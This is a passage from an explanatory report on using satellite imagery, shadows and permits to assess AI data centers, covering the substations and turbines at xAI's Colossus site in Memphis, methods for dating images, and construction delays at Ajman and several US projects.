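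Enclosed substations are harder to identify. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, companies may put the equipment indoors to control its temperature. Elsewhere they may do it to reduce noise, or because they are using gas-insulated switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits and takes up less room than open-air equipment. Epoch AI notes that covered substations in China still have cables coming out of them. Those cables may be the only sign of what the building is, and they aren't visible if they run underground.

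After identifying a substation, an analyst still has to find out whom it serves, because the one nearest a data center may not supply it. xAI's second Memphis site, on Tulane Road, has a very large substation just to the west. But in May 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, reported that xAI was using no significant electricity at the site and hadn't made a final request for power there (MLGW, 2025).

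If older images show that a substation was there before the data center, the utility probably built it for someone else, though it may have started serving the data center later. An analyst can also sometimes follow power lines from the substation to a factory or another customer. These checks are especially important at Colossus because the industrial park also contains a steelworks, a wastewater plant and a large gas-fired power station.

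### The three substations at Colossus

Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows three substations to its northeast, northwest and southeast. Krawec recognized them by their gray rectangular yards and thin steel structures, then used the utility's labels to estimate their capacity.

In July 2024, MLGW published a Google Earth picture in which it outlined two of the substations. MLGW labeled the northeastern one 8 MW and the northwestern one, marked "future," 150 MW. The picture was taken in April 2023, before the xAI project, so the second outline showed only where a substation would go. Krawec saw that the southeastern substation in the 2025 image was roughly the same size as the northwestern one and inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW.

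| Substation | Krawec's estimate | Basis of the estimate | MLGW's figure in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 8 MW | Utility's label | 8 MW supplied to xAI |
| Northwest | 150 MW | Utility's label | 142 MW supplied to xAI |
| Southeast | About 150 MW | Similar size to the northwest substation | 150 MW requested; substation under construction |

Krawec calls the estimate for the third substation broadly accurate, and it agrees with the figure from the utility, MLGW. But the test was not blind, because MLGW had published its figure five months before the satellite took the picture.

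The utility's figures also describe the power that xAI was receiving or had requested, rather than equipment capacity. xAI first requested 150 MW in total, and 8 MW of that came through the old substation, which left 142 MW for the new one. The gap between 142 and 150 therefore doesn't measure how accurately an analyst can judge capacity from size.

The old substation shows why this distinction matters, because it could have supplied 8 MW before its upgrade and 50 MW after it while staying about the same size. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* describes a plan to raise its capacity to 50 MW by adding several circuit breakers, which need not make a yard much larger. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee*, the upgrade would cost $760,000, while xAI was to spend $24 million on the new substation.

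Comparing sizes was still reasonable for the two newer substations because both were for the same customer on the same local grid, and each was meant to meet a request for about 150 MW. But the comparison doesn't give a general rule for megawatts per square meter. Higher-voltage equipment, for example, needs wider gaps between its parts, so two substations of the same size can have very different capacities.

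A substation may also be finished before its full power supply is approved. The southeastern one is visible in the October 2025 image. MLGW had hoped to supply the extra 150 MW by the end of that year, but it first needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies it. The board authorized up to 150 MW more firm power for xAI in February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*, a radio station's report on the meeting. The report doesn't name the site, but the amount matches the request for Colossus. If it is the same 150 MW, the substation was standing at least three months before xAI had approval for the full supply.

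### Counting the turbines at Colossus

Counting turbines is easier than measuring substations, and the count at Colossus changed quickly. Much of the evidence comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents opponents of the turbines, but others can check its pictures, and official records support the most recent count.

| Date | Turbines | Evidence | Permit status |
|---|---|---|---|
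| August 26, 2024 | At least 18 | Reports cited in a letter | No permit and apparently no application |
| March 31, 2025 | 35 | Photographs from an aircraft | No permit; application for 15 under review |
| April 2025 | More than 30 running | Thermal pictures from an aircraft | As above |
| July 1, 2025 | At least 24 | Satellite image | County granted a permit for 15 the next day |
| October 19, 2025 | 12 | Satellite image | Permit for 15 |
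| April 7, 2026 | 12 | County notice | Request to reduce the permit from 15 to 12 |

Krawec's report mistakenly states that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. According to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline of the dispute, the county health department found no permits when the center asked for them in August 2024. xAI didn't apply for one until January 2025, and it still had none when the aircraft flew over in March. Analysts need to check the date on a permit as carefully as the date on an image.

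The photographs could show how many turbines were there, but whether xAI needed permits for them depended on how the rules applied. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2024) argued that at least the four largest turbines needed permits, even if they were temporary. The county said a company could run temporary turbines without permits. The center appealed, but in December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the case as moot. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency revised its rules for turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones require permits.

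Krawec dates the aerial photograph to March 31, 2025, but the law center's timeline lists it under April 9, which is probably when the center released the pictures. The nine-day difference matters little here, but it could matter at a site where turbines arrive every week.

After the center published the photographs, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't show whether he was right, because a turbine can look the same on or off. The center arranged another flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 turbines operating. The thermal images were strong evidence against the mayor's claim about that period, but they couldn't show how many hours each turbine ran or how much electricity it produced.

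According to the law center's timeline, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after receiving a legal notice on June 17. A satellite image from July 1 still showed at least 24 turbines (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center*, 2025), so at least part of the removal happened after that date.

Krawec concluded from the October image that xAI was keeping to its permit, and a later document supports the count of 12. In the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026), CTC Property LLC asks to reduce the number of permitted turbines from 15 to 12. The address is that of Colossus. This suggests that xAI never installed the other three turbines, so Krawec hadn't missed any. The permit covered more than the number of turbines, though. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that they were to have equipment to reduce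 nitrogen oxide emissions, and a count can't show whether that equipment was working.

A correct count of turbines does not give their total capacity, because models differ in size. In August 2024, the law center put 14 of the turbines at a reported 2.5 MW each and the other four at 16 MW each, for a total of 99 MW. If those 14 had been 5 MW models, the total would have been 134 MW. The 27 turbines on trailers at Southaven had a combined capacity of nearly 500 MW, or about 18 MW each. An analyst therefore needs the model as well as the count, and a permit is often the best place to find it. The county notice identifies the 12 turbines at Colossus as Solar SMT-130 units.

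The dispute has since moved to Southaven, just across the state line, where xAI installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Residents began complaining about the noise in November 2025. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* examined the site with thermal drone footage, much as the law center had used a thermal camera in Memphis. In March 2026, Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines, which the law center and its partners appealed. They also sued the company under the Clean Air Act in April.

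By July, xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without securing federal clean air permits, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), which took the number from communications between regulators and the company. In September, Gaffney (2026) reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the expansion.

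## Dating a single picture from its timestamp and shadows

Every count of turbines or chillers needs a date, but a picture can have more than one, as the aerial photograph of Colossus does. Analysts first work out what the date supplied with a picture refers to. If there is no date, or they don't trust it, they estimate one from the shadows.

### Recorded dates

The most reliable date for a satellite picture is usually its acquisition time, which the company that took the picture lists in its catalog. Google Earth gives less detail. It has a single date from the provider for some pictures but only a range for others, in which case it displays the oldest date in the range, according to Google's *How images are collected*. A picture from the summer of 1995 might appear under June 1, even if it was taken in September.

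Because the displayed date is the earliest the picture could be from, it is safe evidence of what hadn't been built by then. If a picture dated June 1 shows no roof, there was no roof on June 1. But if it shows a roof, the builders may have added it months after that date. On the slider for historical images, the date is instead the latest the picture could be from. Time zones can put either date off by a day, and Google warns that some dates are wrong because of human error.

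Google also stitches pictures from different days or months into one seamless view, so one hall of a data center could appear as it was in March beside another as it was in July. The displayed date may change as the cursor crosses the view, so an analyst should check it over each building. Snopes' *Google Earth Satellite Image Does Not Show Airplane Crash in Ocean* traced an apparent wreck to a composite that probably combined several pictures from October 2015. Only one of the original pictures showed the airplane, which was in flight.

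After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defense ministry published satellite pictures that it dated to July 14 and 17. Bellingcat's *How to Find Historical Imagery of Russia's Faked Satellite Photos* (2015) shows how to compare them with Google Earth's images. From this comparison, Bellingcat concluded that the ministry's pictures were from June. DFRLab's *Lie in the Sky* points to a patch of vegetation with a path cut through it that appears in the ministry's July 14 picture but in none of Google Earth's July images of the place.

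That argument depends on Google's dates. In *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine*, a discussion on the forum Metabunk, one participant objected that Google Earth is not a reliable source for image dates. The same post reported that Bellingcat had checked the dates against the catalog of DigitalGlobe, which supplied the pictures, and found them correct. An analyst can check the date of a data-center image the same way.

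Ground photographs are harder to date. The date a picture was posted on social media is only the latest date it could be from. Cameras normally write the time into the file, but many platforms strip this metadata out. Bellingcat's *Suncalc*, a guide to the sun calculator of that name, says the metadata is more likely to survive if somebody sends the picture as a file, so it's worth asking the photographer for the original. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2018) points out that even original metadata isn't proof, because anyone can change it with free software.

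### Calculating a date from a shadow

A shadow gives evidence of the date that doesn't depend on the file. If the ground is level and the object is upright, two lengths give the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon:

tan(sun's elevation) = object's height ÷ shadow's length

A shadow points directly away from the sun, so its direction changes through the day. At the latitude of the Abilene site, it points roughly west in the early morning, due north at solar noon (when the sun is highest) and roughly east in the late afternoon. An analyst who knows where the picture was taken and which way is north can estimate the time of day from the shadow's direction.

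Suppose a 12-meter wall at latitude 32.5° north, about that of Abilene, casts a 9-meter shadow due north. The direction means it is solar noon. Dividing 12 by 9 gives 1.33, which is the tangent of 53.1°. At solar noon, the elevation depends only on the latitude and on the sun's declination, which is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day:

noon elevation = 90° − latitude + declination

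The declination must therefore be −4.4°. Li and colleagues use this approximation, in which N is the day of the year:

declination = −23.44° × cos(360° × (N + 10) ÷ 365)

The result is closest to −4.4° on days 70 and 275, which are March 11 and October 2. There are two dates because the noon sun reaches the same height once as it climbs in spring and again as it sinks in autumn. The formula ignores small changes in Earth's speed around the sun, so its dates can be a couple of days off even when the measurements are perfect. A fuller calculation gives March 9 and October 3 or 4.

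| Measured shadow | Sun's elevation | Spring date | Autumn date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 56.3° | March 19 | September 24 |
| 9 m | 53.1° | March 11 | October 2 |
| 10 m | 50.2° | March 4 | October 9 |

An error of one meter in the shadow's measured length moves each date by about a week. In a satellite picture with 30 cm resolution, the 9-meter shadow is 30 pixels long, and an error of one pixel moves the date by about two days. In a Sentinel-2 image, the whole shadow is shorter than a pixel.

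The shadow's length is much less informative without its direction. On every day between March 11 and October 2, the noon sun is higher than 53°, so it passes through that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon. A 9-meter shadow of unknown direction would therefore rule out only the rest of the year. Shadows also can't show the year, because the sun follows almost the same path every year.

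For other times of day, Li and colleagues give a longer formula:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The hour angle is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon, which rarely falls at 12:00 on the clock. At the Abilene site in 2026, solar noon was at about 1:50 p.m. on March 11 and 1:30 p.m. on October 2. This 20-minute difference could help date a picture that has a trustworthy clock time but no date. The wall's shadow turns by about 8 degrees in 20 minutes around solar noon, which may be enough to tell the two dates apart.

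### Tools for the calculation

Most analysts leave the arithmetic to software. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken* (2021) uses SunCalc to find the time of day from a shadow's length when the date is known. The user doesn't need the object's true height, because only the ratio of height to shadow length matters. If the object is 5.67 centimeters tall on the screen and its shadow is 9.84 centimeters long, the user can enter 5.67 meters as the height and change the time until the calculated shadow is 9.84 meters long.

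When the date is unknown, the user varies it as well. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #1* measures the sun's height and direction in a photograph and tries dates until both match, arriving at March 18, 2025, at 13:13. It gives the sun's direction as 187.19°, which is much more precise than anyone can reliably measure from an ordinary photograph. The sun is also in nearly the same position in late September.

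Bellingcat's Shadow Finder uses a known time to find possible locations. The user enters the date, the time and the lengths of an object and its shadow, and the program draws a ring on a world map through every place where that shadow was possible. The ring includes a 20 percent margin for error, according to Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*. According to Bellingcat's *ShadowMap*, the ShadowMap tool draws the shadows of whole buildings, which helps when a shadow falls across another structure.

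| Tool | What the user enters | What it gives | How it helps with dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunCalc | Place, date, time and object's height | Sun's elevation and direction; shadow length | The user tries dates until the shadow matches |
| Shadow Finder | Date, time, and either two lengths or the sun's elevation | Ring of possible places | The user can reject a claimed date if the site is off the ring |
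| ShadowMap | Place, date, time and models of buildings | Pattern of shadows | The user compares the whole pattern with the picture |

The analyst has to propose dates and test them against the shadow, because none of these tools calculates a date from it. It is easy to stop at the first match without looking for the second.

### Choosing between two dates

The state of construction can usually settle which date is right. If a satellite image from June shows only foundations where the 12-meter wall should be, the picture can't be from March of that year, which leaves October 2.

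The same reasoning works for a picture with no usable shadow. A date bracket is the interval between the last dated image in which a feature is absent and the first in which it is present. Suppose an undated photograph shows a finished steel frame but no roof. It must have been taken after the last satellite image without the finished frame and before the first one with the roof. This works best with features that builders don't normally undo.

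Krawec's series of images for the Federation of American Scientists shows how this could work at the Ajman site. On April 3, 2025, the foundations were incomplete. On August 22, much of the steel frame was up, but bare foundation was still visible at the eastern end of the main building. By November 13, the roof was well advanced. A ground photograph showing steel but no roof at the eastern end must therefore have been taken after August 22. If the roof covered that end by November 13, the photograph must also have been taken before then, which narrows its date to an 83-day window.

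A shadow could narrow that gap. If a 2-meter fence post in the photograph cast a 1-meter shadow at solar noon, the sun's elevation would be 63.4°. At Ajman, that happens around March 18 and September 25, and only the September date fits the construction. An error of up to 3 degrees in the elevation would widen the range to about September 18 to October 3, which is still much shorter than 83 days.

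The noon sun gets lower every day from the June solstice to the December solstice, and higher every day for the rest of the year. A bracket that falls between two consecutive solstices therefore never contains both of the dates that match a shadow. An analyst who has to buy one more satellite image can use this to choose the image's date. For the wall in the earlier example, an image from around the June solstice would separate March from October.

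The BBC's reporters combined several clues to date a video of soldiers in Cameroon. CJR (2018) reports that one building in the video had walls that were not there in November 2014, and that the demolition of another building after February 2016 helped set the latest possible date. A footpath in the video appeared on satellite images only between January and April, according to the BBC's posts as reproduced by El Plural. This made early 2015 probable. The reporters then narrowed the date using SunCalc and the soldiers' shadows, as Poynter (2018) describes.

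The sun is as high in September as in the final range of March 20 to April 5, but the footpath rules out September. Shadows can't show the year, so the 2015 date depends entirely on the other evidence.

### What makes the measurement wrong

Construction sites are often uneven. If the ground falls by 5 centimeters for every meter away from the 12-meter wall, the shadow lengthens from 9 meters to about 9.35, and the calculated date moves by two or three days. Li and colleagues note that the error in the sun's elevation is never larger than the angle of the slope. Similarly, if the object leans, the error is never larger than the angle of the lean, so a steel column is a better choice than a tree, which is more likely to lean.

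An analyst working from a satellite picture may not know the wall's height, and an error of one meter moves the dates in the example by about six days. If a dated image of the finished wall exists, SunCalc can give the sun's elevation at that moment. The wall's height is the shadow's length multiplied by the tangent of that elevation, so a 14.3-meter shadow with the sun at 40° means the wall is 12 meters high. This works only if the wall was the same height in both pictures, which an analyst can't assume while construction continues.

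Measuring in the wrong direction causes a different error. A shadow's length is measured along the sun's rays, from the foot of an object to the shadow of its top. The dark strip beside a wall has that width only if the wall is at right angles to the shadow. If the wall in the example were turned by 30 degrees, the strip would be 7.8 meters wide, but the shadow would still be 9 meters long. An analyst who measured straight across the strip would get a spring date about ten days too late. Measuring from a corner of the building to the shadow of that corner avoids the problem.

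Satellites often photograph a site at an angle, which makes buildings appear to lean. If the satellite's line of sight is 20 degrees from vertical, the top of a 12-meter wall appears 4.4 meters away from its foot. The analyst has to measure the shadow from the foot of the wall, even if the edge of the roof is clearer. If the building hides the foot, a freestanding mast or pole is a better choice.

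Perspective also complicates measurement in ground photographs. Bellingcat's simple method requires the object and its shadow to be roughly at right angles to the camera, on a flat surface, without strong lens distortion. Li and colleagues can correct for other angles if they know the camera's focal length and tilt, but platforms may have removed that information. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* (2025) concludes that no current method finds the exact time without some approximation. If the tip of the shadow touches a recognizable curb or drain, the analyst can sometimes measure the distance from that point to the wall on a good satellite image instead of in the photograph.

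Cloud can remove the shadow altogether, and it also blocks satellite images, which widens the date bracket when the analyst most needs a narrow one. Even in clear weather, shadows have soft edges because the sun is a disc about half a degree wide. The edge of the 9-meter shadow would be a blurred strip about 17 centimeters wide, a little more than half a pixel at 30-centimeter resolution.

The accuracy of the calculated date also depends on the time of year. The noon sun climbs about 0.4 degrees a day in March, but its height barely changes near a solstice. During the three weeks before June 21, the noon shadow of the 12-meter wall shortens by only about 30 centimeters, from 2.2 meters to 1.9. In late December the shadow is almost 18 meters long, and an analyst who measures it one meter too short can get a date as early as the start of December or as late as January 11.

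Li and colleagues calculated the smallest change to a photograph's date that their method could detect in New York. At noon, it was 13 days from March 21, 32 days from December 21 and 40 days from June 21. A summer photograph may therefore have a precise time of day but only a rough date.

### Accuracy in published tests

*Measuring the eccentricity of the Earth orbit* (2012) used the shadow of a nail in a piece of plywood to measure the sun's elevation to within about one degree. In the wall example, a one-degree error would put the date off by two or three days. But the author could set the nail upright and lay a ruler on the shadow, which an analyst can't do with someone else's photograph.

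Bellingcat tested its method on a photograph of a guard in Jerusalem and calculated a time of 09:37, six minutes before the time in the camera's metadata. The test covered one picture, under good conditions and with a known date. For a video from Yemen, Bellingcat recommended a window of 15 minutes on either side of the calculated time.

Li and colleagues used a larger sample of 200 smartphone photographs from 16 cities in China, Japan and the United States, and report an error of 2.98 degrees in the sun's elevation. A one-meter error in the 9-meter shadow would have about the same effect. It is therefore reasonable to expect a good ground photograph taken near noon in March or October to give a date accurate to within a week either way.

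Their main test was whether the sun's position matched a claimed date, time and place. The program accepted 92.5 percent of the true claims and wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false ones. It also rejected a false claim about a picture of an explosion, which people had shared as showing Xuzhou, China, at 16:50 on June 15, 2017. The sun should have been 29.1° above the horizon then, but the shadows put it between 52° and 58°. The picture was from Baoding, in April. Rejecting the claim required much less precision than finding the right date would have.

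*SUNDIAL* (2023) tested software that builds a three-dimensional model of a place from several satellite images and works out the sun's direction in each. The test used 30 cm images of four locations in Jacksonville, Florida, with 10 to 25 images per location. With the location known, the average error in the estimated capture time was 5 to 15 minutes, depending on the location. The method needs a set of images, and the published errors are for time, so they don't show how accurately it would estimate a date.

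AI models do much worse when they guess from a photograph alone. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 ground photographs from 80 countries. The best model at estimating the time of day was off by an average of 3 hours and 36 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 36 minutes for geology and geography graduates. The best model at identifying the month was right 48 percent of the time, slightly better than the graduates' 46 percent. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models tested, was right only 19 percent of the time. Some models confused sunrise with sunset, so their estimates were about 11 hours off.

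Those models are now well behind the best available. Both they and the graduates had to guess without knowing the location. *GTPred* (2026) notes that most earlier methods for predicting when a picture was taken need the location or part of the date. Someone studying a data center usually has that information already, so a model's guess from the picture alone adds little to a measured shadow and a few dated satellite images.

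## Dating construction stages and the start of operation

A satellite image with a reliable date shows how far construction had progressed on one day. To turn a series of images into a history of the site, an analyst has to recognize each stage of the work and estimate when it began or ended. Dating the start of operation is hardest, because a finished data center looks much the same whether its computers are on or off.

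Krawec's report for the Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages. In the table, the resolutions for clearing and roofing are based on what Sentinel-2 showed at Krawec's Ajman site, and those for equipment come from Krawec's guide. The rest are estimated from the size of the objects.

| Stage | What an image shows | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare soil, fences, new roads | 10 m |
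| Laying out the data hall | Level ground in the shape of the building | 10 m for the outline |
| Foundations | Dark or pale slabs | 50 cm |
| Steel frame | Thin lines, with shadows across the slab | 50 cm or finer |
| Roof | Large pale surface | 10 m for the whole roof, 50 cm for gaps |
| Cladding | Walls | A view from the side |
| Cooling, generators and substation | Rows of machines and a gray yard | 50 cm; finer than 30 cm for small fans |
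| Commissioning | Moving fans, water vapor or heat | About 30 cm for large fans; 3.5 m or finer for heat |

Each building needs its own dates, because one building on a campus may be operating while the next is still bare soil. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described buildings 5 to 8 as having finished structures and roofs but did not confirm that they were operating.

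Land clearing is good evidence that a project is real. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) counted 136 gigawatts of projects with cleared land, and companies had canceled only one of these projects, a 150 MW solar farm. However, the count includes power plants as well as data centers, and recently cleared projects have had little time to fail. Clearing is also weak evidence of when a project will finish.

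### The width of a date bracket

A change that appears between two images could have happened on any day between them. The midpoint of this date range is a reasonable single guess, and it can be wrong by at most half the range.

Cloud widens brackets more than one might expect. Suppose a satellite passes every 5 days and one pass in four is clear, at random. Clear images are then 20 days apart on average, but the average bracket is 35 days, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If p is the share of passes that are clear:

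average bracket = days between passes × (2 − p) ÷ p

If half the passes are clear, the average falls to 15 days. Real brackets are often wider than the formula predicts because cloudy days tend to cluster.

An analyst can halve a bracket by buying an image taken near its middle. Four such purchases, each based on the result of the last, would reduce a one-year bracket to about 23 days. This only works if a satellite happened to photograph the site on suitable days.

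The earlier image must also be good enough to show that the feature was absent. SynMax originally reported no clearing at a 40 MW data center near Glasgow. According to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026), the company then rechecked its archive and found that builders had cleared the land in January 2026. The site was so small that the early work fell below SynMax's usual detection threshold.

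Analysts can also disagree about what counts as the start of a stage. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* dates the start of clearing for the two northern buildings of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, to May 31, 2024. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) gives February 22, 2025, for the land under the first building. The two dates may mark different events, such as the first work anywhere on the plot and the point when one building's land was bare. Measuring construction time from one date instead of the other would change the result by almost nine months.

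### Detecting change automatically

Plants absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, which lies just beyond what people can see. Bare soil and concrete reflect the two more equally. The normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) uses this difference to measure greenness:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 45 percent of near-infrared light and 5 percent of red light has an NDVI of 0.8. If the soil left after clearing reflects 30 percent and 25 percent, the NDVI falls to about 0.09. A program can look for drops like this without recognizing any buildings.

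Crops and weather also change the index. To account for this, *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov, 2026) combined Sentinel-2 images into one cloud-free picture per year, always from around the month when the area is greenest. It then subtracted the NDVI of the surrounding countryside, so the effect of a district-wide drought would largely cancel out.

The program flags construction in the first year when a site's relative greenness falls more than three standard deviations below its average for 2017 to 2019. At Hyperion, Meta's data center on Louisiana farmland, relative greenness stayed within about 0.15 of zero through 2023. Construction began in 2024, and relative greenness fell to −0.43 in 2025 and −0.53 in 2026, while the surrounding land hardly changed.

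Three years is a small sample for estimating normal variation. If a site's values in those years were 0.02, −0.03 and 0.04, the program would flag anything below about −0.10. A dip as large as Hyperion's in 2023, before construction began there, would then trigger a false alarm. Janosov checked the detections by eye, which should have caught many such mistakes.

The method found a construction break at 19 of 42 large American data centers. The other 23 may be older than the satellite record or stand on ground that was already clear. Janosov has not yet compared the results with independent construction dates. The method uses only one picture per year, so it can date each break only to the year. This makes it more useful for finding sites to examine than for checking whether a company missed a deadline by three months. It would also be little help in a desert, because it relies on vegetation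 loss.

Radar could help in deserts and under clouds. A radar satellite measures how strongly its pulses return from the ground. Smooth pavement reflects most of a pulse away from the satellite, so it looks dark. Walls and steel frames often send the pulse back after it bounces off the ground, so they look bright. A program can compare images from the same orbit and flag places that brighten and stay bright. Parked trucks and stacks of steel can also cause this, so an analyst still needs an optical image to identify the construction stage.

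### Construction at Ajman

Krawec mainly tests construction dating on a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna Data Centers, announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each, with a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The table combines Krawec's images and account of the announcements.

| Date | Satellite image | Khazna's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced yards with vehicles, materials and storage units | None confirming the location |
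| October 14, 2024 | Outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | |
| October 15, 2024 | | Ground broken; operation by the third quarter of 2025; completion within 15 months |
| November 16, 2024 | Dark line recognizable as the start of a paved road | |
| April 3, 2025 | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east | |
| April 21, 2025 | | "Steel structures" complete; initial phase due for completion in December 2026 |
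| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Much of the steel frame up, but bare foundation at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

The images support the claim that builders had broken ground by October 15. Even the free Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows disturbed earth, though the dark line is identifiable as a road only in a sharper image taken a month later.

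Krawec rejects the April 21 claim about the steel mainly because of the April 3 image. That image can't show what was standing on April 21, but it makes a finished frame very unlikely, because the builders would have had to complete the foundations and put up the steel for a huge building in 18 days.

The later images provide a better test because builders don't normally take down a new steel frame. If part of the frame was missing after April 21, it was missing on April 21 too. The May 28 image suggests that the foundations were still unfinished, but contractors sometimes pour a floor after the steel is up, so this doesn't rule out a frame. The August 22 image is much stronger evidence because it shows bare foundation and no steel at the eastern end, four months after the announcement. Google Earth's dates can be wrong, but this one would have to be off by that much for the claim to be true.

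This shows the frame of the whole building wasn't complete when Khazna made the announcement. But Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." It might have meant the steel inside the foundations, or beams that a factory had finished but nobody had yet put up. Satellite images couldn't disprove either claim. Khazna might also have meant only the initial phase, which the same announcement mentions. To test that, an analyst would need to know which halls belonged to that phase and whether their frames were standing in April.

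Krawec suggests that the announcement was optimistic or timed to make progress look faster. The images can't establish a motive, because they would look the same if the press release had been badly worded.

The opening date is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on what "steel structures" means. The frame was still incomplete on August 22, which left 39 days to finish it, add a roof, install the equipment and test everything before the third quarter ended. In April, Khazna had already given December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. If that phase includes the first working halls, the opening had slipped by at least 15 months. The new date is about 26 months after the original announcement, within the 18 to 30 months that Krawec gives as typical from concept to commissioning.

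### How many projects are late

The Financial Times used the same kind of evidence in April 2026 to report that major American data centers due that year would probably be more than three months late. According to Tom's Hardware, SynMax's data showed possible delays at about 40 percent of sites. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* adds that construction had not begun on 60 percent of the projects due in 2027.

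SynMax records when builders clear the land and put up the first structure, then estimates a range of opening dates from the history of earlier projects. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says this analysis uses no permits or interviews. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times also drew on permits, public statements and interviews. SynMax's 40 percent figure refers to "energy projects," which could include power plants, so it isn't clear exactly what it covers.

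Whether a project is late also depends on which promised date is used. In a separate analysis of the cost of delays, SynMax compared progress with the date in a company's financial guidance or in the records of IIR Energy, an industry research group. Companies sometimes move their targets, and a project can then be late by the original date but on time by the current one, so SynMax now tracks both.

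SynMax gave examples in its own post about the newspaper's report. CMH-02-1 and CMH-02-2 are on the same campus.

| Unit | Land clearing | First structure | Proposed opening | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT04 | March 13, 2026 | None by April 23, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | December 12, 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | July 12, 2025 | November 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| CMH-02-2 | February 21, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 |

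CLT04 had no structure 68 days before it was due to open, so it was clear without a model that it would miss its date. The other two units are harder to judge. Although they are neighbors, one took 124 days to go from clearing to the first structure and the other took 31, and SynMax expects the faster one to open more than seven months early.

The model's ranges are wide. SynMax's June estimates for the first building at Vineland run from July 4, 2025, to June 11, 2027, with a median of April 29, 2026. A range of almost two years can't reliably show that a single project is three months late, though errors may partly cancel out over many projects. The building reportedly opened on October 31, 2025, which is within the June range but earlier than the first date SynMax had considered possible in March, December 24, 2025.

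The newspaper's most prominent example was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. Ten buildings with 1.4 gigawatts were planned for delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of further development on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI project, in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction.

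OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is developing the Milam County site, said their projects were on schedule. They may have meant internal schedules or the delivery of a first building. But if the whole Shackelford campus was due in 2026, the images make that date very hard to believe.

Other estimates from early 2026 are similar to SynMax's. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be delayed. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) describes a white paper written with the financial firm Marex. The similar percentages confirm SynMax's estimate less than they appear to, because Sightline's warning rests largely on announced capacity with no sign of construction, while SynMax also counts projects that are under construction but behind schedule.

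Knuhtsen and colleagues object that SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months for data centers that the largest North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. These small changes are good evidence that SemiAnalysis hadn't been surprised, but they don't show that projects were meeting their announced dates, because SemiAnalysis had already discounted many of the companies' promises.

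Counting capacity instead of projects can exaggerate a delay. The Cloudburst project in San Marcos, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, but its developer promised only 50 MW for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that even this part will probably be late, because construction of the building's shell hadn't started by June. They point out that some public estimates for 2026 included all 1.2 GW. Comparing progress with those estimates would make the delay look 24 times as large as it is.

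### Signs that a building is running

Missing equipment is strong evidence that a building isn't running at full capacity. On October 29, 2025, several buildings at Core Scientific's data center in Denton, Texas, had no chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss its target of delivering 250 MW across several sites by the end of the year. The presence of chillers is much weaker evidence that a building is running, because they can stand idle for months while workers install servers. To show that a building is running, an analyst needs evidence that something is moving or giving off heat.

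Satellite images can show that a fan is spinning because many satellites record different colors at slightly different times. They have separate rows of detectors for different colors, and each row passes over the same ground a fraction of a second after the one before. Software then lines up the colors using objects that don't move. A fan blade turns slightly between one color and the next, so it leaves red, green or blue fringes in the image.

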